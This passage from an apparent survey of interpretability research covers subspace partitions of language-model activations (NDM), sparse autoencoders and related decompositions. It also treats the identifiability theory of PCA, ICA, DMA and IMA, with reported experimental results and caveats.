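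Four of the five tests use prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". At the token after the first "John", the model stores the previous token. It uses this to find where the repeated name first appeared, and then avoids that name. Swapping the two names at the start changes the position information, and swapping the names throughout changes the name information. The effect is the drop in the score for "Mary" relative to "John". The fifth test uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The corrupted prompt replaces 32 with 01, and the effect is the drop in the total probability of years after 32. Huang and Hahn averaged each effect over 1,000 prompts.

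To measure how concentrated the effects are, they use the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For S blocks with effects Δ₁, …, Δ_S it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ).

Four blocks with effects of 2 each give 0. Effects of 5, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.375, and effects of 8, 0, 0 and 0 give 0.75, the maximum for four blocks. The maximum for S blocks is (S − 1)/S, so it rises slightly with the number of blocks.

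A partition could score well by having one huge block that contains everything, so Huang and Hahn also compute the coefficient after dividing each effect by the block's dimension. PCA could score well on this second version by putting most of the variance into a small block, so in a third version they divide by the block's variance. Based on example distributions, they judge that a score above 0.6 means the effect is mainly in one block.

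### Results on GPT-2 Small

The strongest baseline, called "Feature", builds subspaces from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that describes each activation with a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The baseline clusters the SAE's directions by cosine similarity and reconstructs activations using one cluster at a time. The main directions of those reconstructions form a subspace, after removing any directions that an earlier cluster has taken. The two PCA baselines put the directions of greatest variance into either the smallest blocks (PCA 1) or the largest (PCA 2). The table gives the unnormalised scores for each test, followed by two averages:

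| Information patched | NDM | Feature | PCA 1 | PCA 2 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 2. Position of the repeated name, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 3. Position of the repeated name, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 4. The repeated name, layer 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 5. Starting year, layer 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
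| Average, unnormalised | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Average of all three versions | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

NDM has the highest overall average, but on unnormalised scores it is practically tied with the Feature baseline, which scores higher on tests 3 and 4. NDM's lead comes from the normalised scores, especially those divided by dimension, where it averages 0.71 and the baseline 0.42. This suggests the baseline's effects were concentrated in its larger blocks. NDM's blocks locate the information more precisely, which is useful, but the results do not show that SAE directions lack the same structure. Clustering by cosine similarity may also be a poor way to find mutually exclusive features, since these need not point in similar directions.

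Test 5 is an example of a high score. One 64-dimensional block out of 13 lowered the probability of valid years by 29.7 percentage points, and the next largest effect was 5.4 points.

Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 training settings by its score on these same tests, so 0.71 is somewhat optimistic. The median setting scored 0.63. All but two settings beat the Feature baseline's 0.56, although that figure was also the best of several. When they collected activations from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's own training data, instead of their usual source, MiniPile, the score was at most 0.61. They suspect that MiniPile works better because it is more varied.

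The results of patching tests also depend on how one corrupts the prompt. *Beyond Patching* (2026) cites earlier findings that different corruptions can yield different circuits for the same task, and that circuits found with one template do not always generalize to paraphrases. Huang and Hahn varied the templates and names but used one kind of corruption for each test. No one appears to have published an independent replication.

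### What the blocks contain

To interpret a block, Huang and Hahn take its activation for one token and search about a million others for those that point in nearly the same direction. They then read the matching passages to find what they share. For the word "a" in a passage about software licences, the matches in one block all had "a" as the current token. The matches in a second block came right after the token "under", those in a third were at about position 118 in the text, and those in a fourth were about licences and permission. Each block captured the same kind of information for other words.

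This is good evidence that the partition separates some meaningful quantities, but it is less clear that it separates all of them. At layer 4, five of the 11 blocks, which together make up 512 of the 768 dimensions, all encode the last few tokens in slightly different ways. For the same token, one indicates a first name and another indicates exactly "John", so they must share information. Two small blocks had no clear interpretation. The block with the largest effect in test 3 was also hard to interpret, because almost all of its activations point in a similar direction.

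### Separating stored knowledge from context

A Gini coefficient measures how concentrated one kind of information is, but two kinds could be concentrated in the same block. The experiment on larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, tests more directly whether different kinds of information are in separate blocks.

The prompt contains the false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by the same statement for the model to complete. The model can copy "Literature" from the context or recall "Physics" from its training. One corrupted prompt replaces both mentions of Planck with an invented name, so the model can still copy but has nothing to recall. The other replaces only the first mention, so the model can still recall "Physics", but the two names no longer match. The researchers used 552 prizewinners for Qwen and 719 for Gemma, and patched one block at every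 token position.

Without patching, Qwen gave the context answer about 60 per cent of the time. Patching a 256-dimensional block from the first corrupted prompt raised this to 100 per cent, while patching the same block from the second left the rate of recalled answers unchanged. That block therefore seems to matter for recall but not for copying. A separate 64-dimensional block showed the opposite pattern. Gemma also had blocks that mattered mainly for one mechanism, whereas the baseline partitions usually produced blocks that affected both.

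The researchers interpret this result cautiously because nobody knows the underlying circuits. A block that affects copying might contain the fact itself, or only a signal that the name has appeared before. They tried several training settings for each model and kept the best. Each partition took about eight hours on one H100 graphics card, compared with two hours for GPT-2 Small, so the computing time is manageable. However, the experiments don't show how NDM would perform on models much larger than 2 billion parameters.

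### When patching creates its own effect

In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that patching a subspace can make it look important when the model does not normally use it. Suppose that coordinate x varies between inputs but has no effect on the output, while y would affect the output but is zero on every real input. The clean activation is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (−1, 0). Replacing the clean activation's component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 with the corrupted one's gives (0, −1). The output changes because y is no longer zero. The diagonal therefore appears to carry information that the model uses, although neither x nor y does.

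Huang and Hahn give three reasons why this should not undermine their results. First, NDM would not produce the diagonal partition. Along the two diagonals, both coordinates equal x/√2, so each determines the other. If neighbouring values of x are a distance δ apart, the total neighbour distance is √2δ for the diagonal partition and δ for the partition into x and y. Second, Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream, through which all information has to pass, and NDM does so. Third, reading the matching passages gives a separate check on what a block contains.

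The first reason is the most convincing, because NDM does not use the patching effects and so cannot select a direction that inflates them. But this reason holds only to the extent that the blocks are independent, and the merging threshold allows some dependence to remain. NDM also reduces dependence across general text, while the patches combine activations from a narrow set of prompts. One could test the worry directly by measuring whether patched activations lie further from their nearest natural neighbours than ordinary activations do.

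### Sparse autoencoders as an alternative basis

SAEs are the most widely used way to decompose a language model's activations without labels. An encoder computes a list of non-negative numbers a from the activation h, and a decoder adds up directions dⱼ of length 1, weighted by these numbers. Training minimises

½‖h − Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|,

summed over many activations. The second term keeps most of the aⱼ, called latents, at zero. There are usually far more latents than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be orthogonal.

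| | NDM | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | a subspace | a single direction |
| Number of units | 11 to 13 in GPT-2 Small | usually many more than the dimensions |
| Geometry | orthogonal subspaces | overlapping directions |
| Assumption about features | exclusive within a group, independent between groups | each one rarely active |
| Units in use for one token | normally all of them | a few |
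| Reconstruction of the activation | exact | approximate |

An SAE latent might indicate that the previous token is "John", while an NDM block encodes the previous token, whatever it is. An ordinary SAE does not group its latents, so finding all the ones for previous tokens would mean inspecting them one by one. Learned dictionaries can also change from one training run to the next. But a latent can be easier to name than a 128-dimensional block, which still has to be interpreted for each input.

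A single direction represents some concepts poorly. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) describe activations for the months of the year that form a ring in the language model Mistral-7B. If a sparse autoencoder can use only one latent at a time, it needs at least 16 directions to approximate every point on a ring of radius 1 to within 0.1, and at least 158 to within 0.01, even if latents can be negative. If it can use two latents at a time, two directions are enough. More generally, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if at most k latents can be active for a feature with d > k dimensions, the number of directions needed grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k) as the allowed error ε shrinks.

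Splitting can occur even when two latents are allowed, because it can lower the sparsity penalty. Representing the point (1, 1) with the two axes requires coefficients of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An extra direction along the diagonal can represent the same point with a penalty of 1.41λ. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding directions can lower the loss in this way even when a complete basis already exists, though their proof covers only this form of penalty.

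Their alternative, SASA, gives each unit a small subspace instead of one direction. Like an SAE, it allows only a few units to be active, whereas NDM assigns every dimension to a block that can be active for every token. In a comparison of the units that respond to month names, the 12 leading latents of an ordinary SAE accounted for 28 per cent of the activity, while two SASA groups accounted for 67 per cent. The larger group contained the whole ring of months in calendar order. On GPT-2, SASA predicted members of concept families from a few coordinates more accurately than an SAE with the same budget, but it reconstructed activations less well.

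### Attributing an output to subspaces or latents

Patching gives each NDM block a score, but the scores need not add up to the total change in the output. If an output is the product of two blocks' values, both equal to 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one, patching either block or both lowers the output by 1, so the separate effects add up to 2. Shapley values, which Huang and Hahn do not compute, would divide the change correctly, giving each block ½. With 11 to 13 blocks, computing them exactly would take between 2,048 and 8,192 runs per prompt, which is feasible for a small model.

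Chormai and colleagues' relevance formula is an alternative that needs less compute. It gives block s a score of (Rₛh)ᵀ(Rₛc), where c is the context vector, and these scores add up to hᵀc.

For an SAE, the corresponding score of latent j is aⱼdⱼᵀc. The part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct also needs a score, like the residuals in TRIM. Suppose h = (3, 1) and c = (1, 2), so the total is 5. If the two coordinates are separate blocks, their scores are 3 and 2. If an SAE instead represents h with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and latents of 2 and 1, the latents' scores are 2 and 2.2, and the unreconstructed part, (0.4, 0.2), has a score of 0.8. An explanation that listed only the latents would omit 16 per cent of the total.

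Patching individual latents can also produce an activation that represents an impossible text. If the corrupted prompt replaces John with Mary, switching on the latent for "previous token is Mary" leaves the one for John active, so the activation represents both names as the previous token. A proper replacement must also switch off the John latent, which requires knowing which latents exclude each other. Patching an NDM block replaces the whole mutually exclusive group at once.

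*DePass* (2025) tracks a subspace's contribution through the rest of the network. It splits an activation into the part inside a chosen subspace and the part orthogonal to it, then carries both through the later layers. Its main example uses a classifier's weights to define a subspace for a text's language and treats the orthogonal part as representing the text's meaning. The same calculation could start from NDM's blocks.

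### Regions and attention heads

NDM applies one rotation to every activation at a given layer, although the useful directions may differ between topics. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divide the activation space into between 1,000 and 32,000 regions, each with a centre and its own ten-dimensional subspace. An activation in region k is

h = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

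where μₖ is the centre, the columns of Wₖ span the subspace and z gives the position within it. As with DRSA's subspaces, the individual axes have no meaning of their own. In one region of Llama-3.1-8B, the centre represented film and television genres in general, and directions within the region separated fantasy from detective stories.

They tested how well each basis isolates a known variable, using labels to select the relevant units. For the continent of an entity in Gemma-2-2B, their method scored 85.7 per cent, compared with 71.7 for an SAE and 70.0 for PCA. For the position of the answer in multiple-choice questions on Llama, it scored 70.5, compared with 74.3 for PCA and 91.7 for a method that learns the subspace from labels. They cite NDM but do not compare their method with it. The continent task would not suit NDM well, because methods score higher on it if they separate a city's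 country from its continent. Huang and Hahn expect NDM to merge the two, since the country determines the continent.

*Beyond Components* (2025) looks for directions within individual attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. It starts from the singular vectors of each head's weights and learns which of them a task needs. On the same Mary and John task, heads from the known circuit used several of these directions strongly, while other heads used almost none. The directions show which operations a head performs, but they are selected for one task, so they do not divide the activation in a single way that can be used across tasks.

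## What must be assumed to recover the true factors

Huang and Hahn could check their partitions of toy networks because they had chosen the feature groups themselves. For a real network, nobody knows the true groups. The best substitute for checking against them is a proof of identifiability, which means that only the true factors satisfy a method's criterion under assumptions one can defend.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) calls a model identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. Its counterexample is a simulated coin toss, in which a computer draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and shows heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on μ/σ, so no algorithm can distinguish μ = 1 and σ = 1 from μ = 2 and σ = 2,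 however many tosses it is given.

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, adapt the definition to learned bases. The true factors z generate an image x = g(z), a trained encoder turns the image into an activation e = f(x), and a method returns a matrix M whose rows are the learned directions. The method identifies the true factors if it guarantees that

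Me = PSz for every z,

where P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the coordinates, and S is an invertible diagonal matrix, which rescales them. If the true factors are size and hue, the learned ones may be −½ × hue and 3 × size, but not size + hue. The remaining freedom does no harm to most attributions. Reordering only changes the labels, and Integrated Gradients gives the same scores whatever the units.

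### Why independence is not enough

Independent Gaussian factors of equal variance stay independent under any rotation, as already seen with ICA and the α factors of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues. This is because their joint density, exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)/2π for two standard normal factors, depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation preserves. Counting parameters also shows the ambiguity. For two variables, a covariance matrix has three distinct entries and a mixing matrix has four, so one parameter, the angle of rotation, is left undetermined.

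ICA removes the ambiguity if the factors are not Gaussian and the mixing is linear, but if the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, no assumption about the distribution of the factors removes it. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; journal version 1999) that there are then always infinitely many solutions. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) explains the result with a construction that takes any two variables x₁ and x₂ and produces a function of both that is independent of x₁.

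One such function is a percentile. A person's height is independent of the percentile of their arm span among people of the same height, because that percentile is uniform between 0 and 1 at every height. Likewise, arm span is independent of the percentile of height among people with the same arm span. If independence were the only requirement, any measured variable could therefore pass as a true factor. Requiring the factors to be non-Gaussian would not exclude any of these solutions, because stretching a coordinate can give it any continuous distribution.

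In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a related theorem about disentanglement. Any independent factors with a density can be re-expressed in infinitely many ways as new factors that have the same joint distribution but each depend on every old factor.

The theorem also covers distributions that a plain rotation would change. Suppose two factors are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Convert each to a standard normal variable, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. The point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (0.82, 0.82). The new factors are again independent and uniform, but each one mixes the two originals. A generator that converts the new factors back to the originals and then proceeds as before produces exactly the same images. A method given only the images cannot distinguish the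 two generators, so if its output is disentangled with respect to one generator's factors, it is entangled with respect to the other's.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinite data. It assumes that the factors are independent (though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones), that the generator can be anything, and that the method is given only the images. Real generators may have more structure, so a method could still succeed on particular data if it happens to have a built-in bias towards solutions with the same structure.

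To see how often this happened in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, combining six VAE methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets. The seed and the penalty strength mattered more than the method. Stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the randomly sampled codes but, unintentionally, generally raised that of the codes' means. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises covariance between the means directly. Most users take the mean as the representation, so they may be explaining a network in coordinates that the penalty has made more dependent.

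### What PCA and ICA can recover

Leemann and colleagues make the problem solvable by assuming that the encoder has already undone the nonlinear part. Its activation is then e = Dz, where D is an unknown invertible matrix, and only a matrix M remains to be found. They prove four theorems under this assumption, each using a different property to determine M.

The PCA theorem requires D to be orthonormal, meaning that the encoder stores the true factors along orthogonal directions without stretching them. It also requires the factors to be uncorrelated and to have unequal variances. Any orthonormal M that makes the coordinates uncorrelated then recovers the factors up to order and sign. For example, if two factors have variances of 4 and 1, rotating them by 45 degrees gives them a covariance of 1.5, so that rotation can be ruled out. If both variances were 4, the covariance would be zero at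 every angle, and no rotation could be ruled out this way.

ICA allows any invertible D, but it requires the factors to be independent, with at most one of them Gaussian, for the reason the kurtosis example illustrated.

The height and arm-span data show how PCA can fail to recover the true factors. Suppose the true factors are height and the part of arm span that height does not predict, x₂ − 0.8x₁. These are uncorrelated and have unequal variances, but their directions are not orthogonal. PCA would return u and v, which each mix both factors, and nothing in its output would indicate a problem.

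Both theorems also exclude correlated factors, which are common in photographs. If most jack-o'-lanterns in a network's training images appear in the dark, people need separate coordinates for darkness and pumpkins to notice that the network confuses the two. Leemann and colleagues give the example of an ImageNet classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Their other two theorems allow any distribution of the factors but restrict how the factors affect an image.

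### Factors that change different pixels

The third theorem assumes disjoint mechanisms, meaning that in any given image, each pixel responds to small changes in at most one factor. In a picture of a bird, for example, one factor might control the wings and another the legs. The affected areas can move from image to image as long as they do not overlap. The generator's Jacobian J_g is a matrix with one row per pixel and one column per factor, and its entries are the rates at which each pixel changes with each factor. Under this assumption, no row has more than one nonzero entry.

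Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) looks for the same pattern in the encoder. Each row of the encoder's Jacobian, J_f, is a gradient heatmap for one coordinate of e. DMA finds a matrix M such that the rows of MJ_f, which are the heatmaps of the learned factors, do not overlap. By the theorem, any such M recovers the true factors up to order and scale.

Consider an image with four pixels, where z₁ sets the brightness of the first two and z₂ that of the last two. Suppose the encoder returns the sum and the difference of the two factors. Its heatmaps are

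(½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½),

which overlap everywhere. Adding them gives (1, 1, 0, 0), and subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 0, 1, 1). These don't overlap, and they correspond to 2z₁ and 2z₂.

With perfect gradients, one image is enough to find M. One selects as many linearly independent columns of J_f as there are factors and inverts the resulting square matrix. In the example, the columns for pixels 1 and 3 give exactly the sum and difference just described. Since gradients of trained networks are noisy, Leemann and colleagues usually minimise a loss over many images instead:

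L(M) = E‖arn[MJ_f(x)] arn[MJ_f(x)]ᵀ − I‖²,

where arn takes the absolute value of every entry and then scales each row to length 1, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. The off-diagonal entries of the product measure how much two heatmaps overlap. In the example, the loss is 2 for the mixed coordinates and 0 for the separated ones.

The proof requires a "faithful" encoder, which stores all the factors linearly and ignores every change to the image that no factor could cause. An encoder can easily violate the second condition without changing its output on any real image. Pixels 3 and 4 in the example are always equally bright, so an encoder could add half of their difference to its estimate of z₁ without changing the estimate. But the heatmap for z₁ would then change from (½, ½, 0, 0) to (½, ½, ½, −½), which overlaps with the heatmap for z₂. Adversarial perturbations exploit the fact that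 ordinary image classifiers respond to patterns that natural images lack, so the condition holds only approximately in practice.

### Factors that change the image in orthogonal ways

Disjoint mechanisms cannot describe the colour and position of the same object, because both affect the same pixels. The fourth theorem uses a weaker condition, independent mechanisms, which Gresele and colleagues proposed in 2021. It allows two factors to affect the same pixels if their effects are orthogonal, so that the products of the two effects, added up over all pixels, come to zero. Moving a bright bar upwards, for instance, brightens the pixels at its top edge and darkens those at its bottom edge. Making the bar brighter changes both edges in the same direction, so the products at the two edges cancel out. (The word "independent" refers here to the effects on the image, and the factors themselves may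 be correlated.)

Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) therefore looks for an M that makes the heatmaps orthogonal. Its loss is DMA's without the absolute values. Orthogonality alone is not enough to recover the true factors. In the four-pixel image, the heatmaps for the sum and the difference, (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½), are already orthogonal, so the loss is zero even though both coordinates mix the true factors.

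Leemann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sky divided into two factors, "left sky" and "right sky". They say that if these always affect the image equally strongly, the factors could just as well be "lower sky" and "upper sky". Strictly speaking, no mixture of left and right can separate top from bottom. IMA cannot exclude the alternative in the four-pixel image, where one coordinate is the brightness of the whole sky and the other is the contrast between its two sides.

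The theorem therefore also requires that, between two images, the squared length of each factor's heatmap change by a different ratio. Suppose that in a second image z₁ has twice its usual effect on the pixels, while z₂ has its usual effect. The heatmap for z₁ becomes (¼, ¼, 0, 0), since the encoder now needs a larger change in the pixels to infer the same change in z₁. Its squared length falls by a factor of four, while that of the z₂ heatmap stays the same. The heatmaps for the sum and the difference are now (¼, ¼, ½, ½) and (¼, ¼, −½, −½). Their dot product is −⅜, so they are not orthogonal, and the mixing can be detected.

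IMA can fail to recover the true factors even when one has a stronger effect than the other. If z₁ had twice its usual effect in every image, 2z₁ + z₂ and 2z₁ − z₂ would always have orthogonal heatmaps, and IMA could return these mixtures instead.

### The DCI score

To test recovery, one needs data with known factors and a measure of how well the learned factors match them. Leemann and colleagues mainly use the disentanglement part of DCI, which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness and which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018. It works as follows:

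1. Train a predictor for each true factor, with the learned factors as its inputs.
2. Record how important each learned factor is to each predictor, and rescale these numbers so that they add up to 1 for each learned factor.
3. Score each learned factor as 1 minus the entropy of its importances, divided by the largest entropy possible.
4. Average the scores.

A learned factor that helps predict only one true factor scores 1, and one that is equally useful for predicting all of them scores 0. Intermediate scores can overstate how well the factors are separated. With six true factors, a learned factor that mixes two of them equally still scores 0.61. If four learned factors scored 1 and the other two each mixed the same pair equally, the average would be 0.87.

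DCI also needs data in which the factors are uncorrelated. If floor colour and wall colour are correlated, a coordinate that encodes only floor colour also helps to predict wall colour, so its score falls even though it doesn't mix the two. Leemann and colleagues therefore trained their models and fitted the bases on correlated data, but computed the scores on uncorrelated data. This is possible only for datasets whose factors can be varied at will.

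### Tests with known factors

The first experiments used synthetic images with exact gradients, so that each assumption could be met or broken on purpose. In FourBars, three bars change from black to white and a fourth moves up and down. Each factor affects different pixels, but their effects have the same magnitudes. DMA scored 1.00 and IMA 0.24. In ColorBar, a single bar changes its colour, width and vertical position, so the affected pixels overlap, but the effects are orthogonal. IMA scored 1.00 and DMA 0.26. These results match the theorems and show how badly each method can fail when its condition does not hold.

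The next experiments used Shapes3D, a set of rendered images of an object in a room, with six true factors. Leemann and colleagues made two factors at a time correlated by sampling images so that the difference between the two factors, each on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of s = 0.4. They trained four kinds of VAE on these images, each with five random seeds, and applied PCA, ICA, IMA and DMA to the codes. Besides the FactorVAE and β-TCVAE described earlier, they used BetaVAE, which gives extra weight to one term of the VAE objective, and DipVAE, which penalises covariance. Four of the twelve combinations show the range of results:

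| Model | Correlated factors | Own axes | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | floor and background colour | 0.497 | 0.263 | 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.641 |
| DipVAE | floor and background colour | 0.631 | 0.158 | 0.630 | 0.644 | 0.684 |
| β-TCVAE | orientation and size | 0.659 | 0.450 | 0.627 | 0.638 | 0.748 |
| FactorVAE | orientation and size | 0.712 | 0.556 | 0.340 | 0.595 | 0.556 |

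DMA had the highest score in eleven of the twelve combinations. Some of the increases are modest, but averaging over six factors dilutes them. When Leemann and colleagues scored only the two correlated factors, the BetaVAE result rose from 0.579 to 0.868. PCA lowered the score in every combination, probably because a VAE pulls the variances of the coordinates it uses towards the same value, and PCA needs them to differ.

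The exception was FactorVAE with correlated orientation and size, where DMA replaced the model's fairly good axes with worse ones, lowering the score from 0.712 to 0.556. Someone without the true factors could not have known this, because DMA returns a basis with little overlap between heatmaps whether it improves the axes or worsens them. Orientation and size are also hard for DMA to separate in principle, since both affect the object's outline.

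DMA's advantage over the model's own axes depends on how correlated the factors are. When the factors were uncorrelated, DMA scored higher than those axes in two of the four VAEs and lower in the other two, by a wide margin for FactorVAE. Its advantage was more consistent when the factors were Gaussian and strongly correlated, a setting that rules out ICA. For correlations of up to 0.85, DMA and IMA scored 0.145 higher on average than BetaVAE's own axes. At higher correlations the advantage disappeared, possibly because the encoder had merged the two factors into one, which no matrix could then separate.

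A classifier has no reason to keep its factors apart, so it is a harder test. Leemann and colleagues trained one to sort Shapes3D images into eight classes, which depended on the object's colour, shape and orientation and the wall's colour. The classifier had a six-dimensional hidden layer. A smaller s means a stronger correlation between two of the colours:

| Basis | No correlation | s = 0.2 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.1 |
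|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own axes | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.238 |
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.409 |
| IMA | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| DMA | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.435 |

Without correlation, ICA scored 0.652 and DMA 0.369. Training had pulled the activations into separate clusters, and ICA works well on such non-Gaussian data. With correlation at s = 0.2, DMA scored higher than ICA, 0.392 to 0.311, although its lead over PCA was within the margin of error. The right choice therefore depends on whether the true factors are correlated, which users must judge from what they know about the data. Even DMA, the best method under correlation, scored low, so most of its learned factors must still have been mixtures.

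### Where the assumptions fail

All four theorems assume that the activation is a linear function of the true factors. Leemann and colleagues cite nonlinear encoding as one reason perfect scores are usually unattainable. A circular factor, such as the months of the year in Mistral-7B, cannot be represented by a single linear coordinate.

The assumptions about pixels also hold only roughly, even in simple scenes. In Shapes3D, the colours of the floor and the wall affect different pixels, but the colour, size and shape of the object affect overlapping ones. In a photograph, moving a lamp changes the brightness of almost everything. The theorems do not quantify how much a small violation matters, so one has to rely on experiments.

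On MPI3D-real, a set of photographs of a moving robot arm, the results were much weaker. The highest DCI score, 0.383, came from β-TCVAE's own axes, and DMA and IMA lowered it to 0.327 and 0.323. Leemann and colleagues attribute the low scores to poor encoders, since the models reconstructed the background well but blurred the arm and the objects. In BetaVAE, IMA did best for all three pairs of correlated factors, so DMA is not always the better choice.

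They also applied both methods to a classifier of 200 bird species, looking for 30 directions in a 512-dimensional layer. One DMA direction ran from black birds to white ones. Nobody knows the true factors of these photographs, so they could only compare the directions with attributes that people had labelled. DMA's directions matched these attributes best, while those from PCA and ICA were hardly better than random directions.

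### What extra information buys

The impossibility results assume that only the images are available. Often there is other information, such as when or where each image was recorded. Suppose that this auxiliary variable, u, changes the distributions of the factors, while the factors remain independent given u. Each value of u is called an environment.

For example, suppose two uncorrelated Gaussian factors both have a variance of 1 indoors, but have variances of 4 and 1 outdoors. Any rotation leaves them uncorrelated indoors, but a 45-degree rotation gives them a covariance of 1.5 outdoors. Only the original axes are uncorrelated in both environments. Outdoor variances of 4 and 4 would not help, because the two variances have to change by different ratios. The magnitude condition in IMA is the same requirement, and its proof uses the same algebra, with two images in place of two environments.

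The principle extends to nonlinear generators. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that nonlinear ICA becomes identifiable when u changes the factors' distributions in a sufficiently varied way, or when the data are time series with suitable structure. If a network processes sensor recordings or video, the order of the data may therefore be enough to recover the factors without labels. Shuffling the recordings before fitting the basis would remove this information.

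Another option is to use pairs of observations that differ in only a few factors, as Locatello and others did in 2020 work cited by Leemann and colleagues. If two photographs differ only in the object's size, only one coordinate of a disentangled representation should change, whereas if a rotation had mixed that coordinate with another, both would change. The user does not have to know which factor changed or by how much. But such pairs are hard to find in an existing dataset, and consecutive video frames often differ in many factors at once.

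### Recovering only the factors one cares about

Guaranteeing the recovery of every factor may require more environments than anyone can collect. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) instead recover only concepts chosen in advance. They define a concept as a direction a in the latent space, and its value for an input with latent vector z is t = ⟨a, z⟩.

The data consist of an ordinary collection of inputs and several filtered versions of it. Filtering for a concept value of b keeps inputs whose t is close to b, allowing for some Gaussian noise in the selection. If the original density is p(z) and the noise has variance 1, the filtered density is proportional to

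p(z) exp(−(t − b)²/2).

Suppose one collection is filtered for b = 0 and another for b = 2. Dividing one density by the other cancels p(z), and the log of the ratio is 2t plus a constant. A classifier that learns to tell the collections apart must therefore compute t, up to scale and shift. Because p(z) cancels, the concept may depend on every other property of the inputs. The generator can be any differentiable function that maps different latent points to different inputs.

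For n concepts, the theorem requires n + 2 datasets, including the unfiltered one. A filter may combine several concepts, but the filters must be varied enough that, for example, given any two concepts, some filter uses the first without the second. The number of datasets does not depend on the size of the latent space, so five concepts require seven datasets even with 1,000 latent dimensions. Rajendran and colleagues calculate that the existing proof for iVAE, a VAE that uses auxiliary variables, would require 2n + 1 environments in the same setting.

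The critical assumption is that filtering depends only on the chosen concepts. If people asked to select dark red objects also tended to choose sharp photographs, the ratio of densities would also depend on sharpness, and the recovered concept would mix sharpness with the intended concept. In synthetic tests that met the assumptions and used nonlinear generators, the average correlation between recovered and true concept values was between 0.87 and 0.96. These tests had at most four concepts in eight latent dimensions.

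Rajendran and colleagues also apply their framework to the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA, assuming that it already represents truthfulness linearly. Steering the model's activations with their method raised its accuracy on a test of truthful answers from 25.7 to 29.5 per cent, while an earlier method reached 28.8 per cent. This shows that the framework can lead to useful interventions, but it does not test whether the framework recovers the true factors, since nobody knows the model's true coordinate for truthfulness.

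### Sparse dictionaries

None of the theorems above applies to sparse autoencoders, because their dictionaries have more directions than the activation has dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats the learned directions as candidates for the model's features, which can be called identified only if further conditions hold.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) studies a weaker property that one can measure without knowing the true features. It calls an SAE nearly identifiable if separate training runs return almost the same directions and latents, up to order and sign. Agreement between runs is necessary for recovering the true features, because two different answers cannot both be right, but it is not sufficient. For example, PCA returns u and v for the height and arm-span data every time, whatever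 the true factors are.

They first prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary may not determine the latents. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and each activation may use two of them. The activation (2, 1) equals 2 times the first direction plus the second, but also the first plus √2 times the third. Both codes are exact and equally sparse, but they give different explanations. With the context vector (1, 2), the first code attributes 2 to each of its latents, while the second attributes 1 to the first direction and 3 to the third.

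The remedy is a condition on the dictionary, which they adapt from the theory of compressed sensing. For a list of latents z and a dictionary D, it requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

with a small δ. The original version has to hold for every possible combination of a few directions, which is impractical to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for directions that appear in the codes of two actual inputs taken together. The three directions above fail this test. Subtracting the second code from the first gives latents of 1, 1 and −√2, whose squared length is 4, but the corresponding activation is exactly zero.

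If two SAEs satisfy the condition and reconstruct the activations well, their dictionaries and latents must nearly agree, and the difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. The theorem also assumes that the data is varied. For example, no two directions can always be active together, because then there would be no way to tell them apart.

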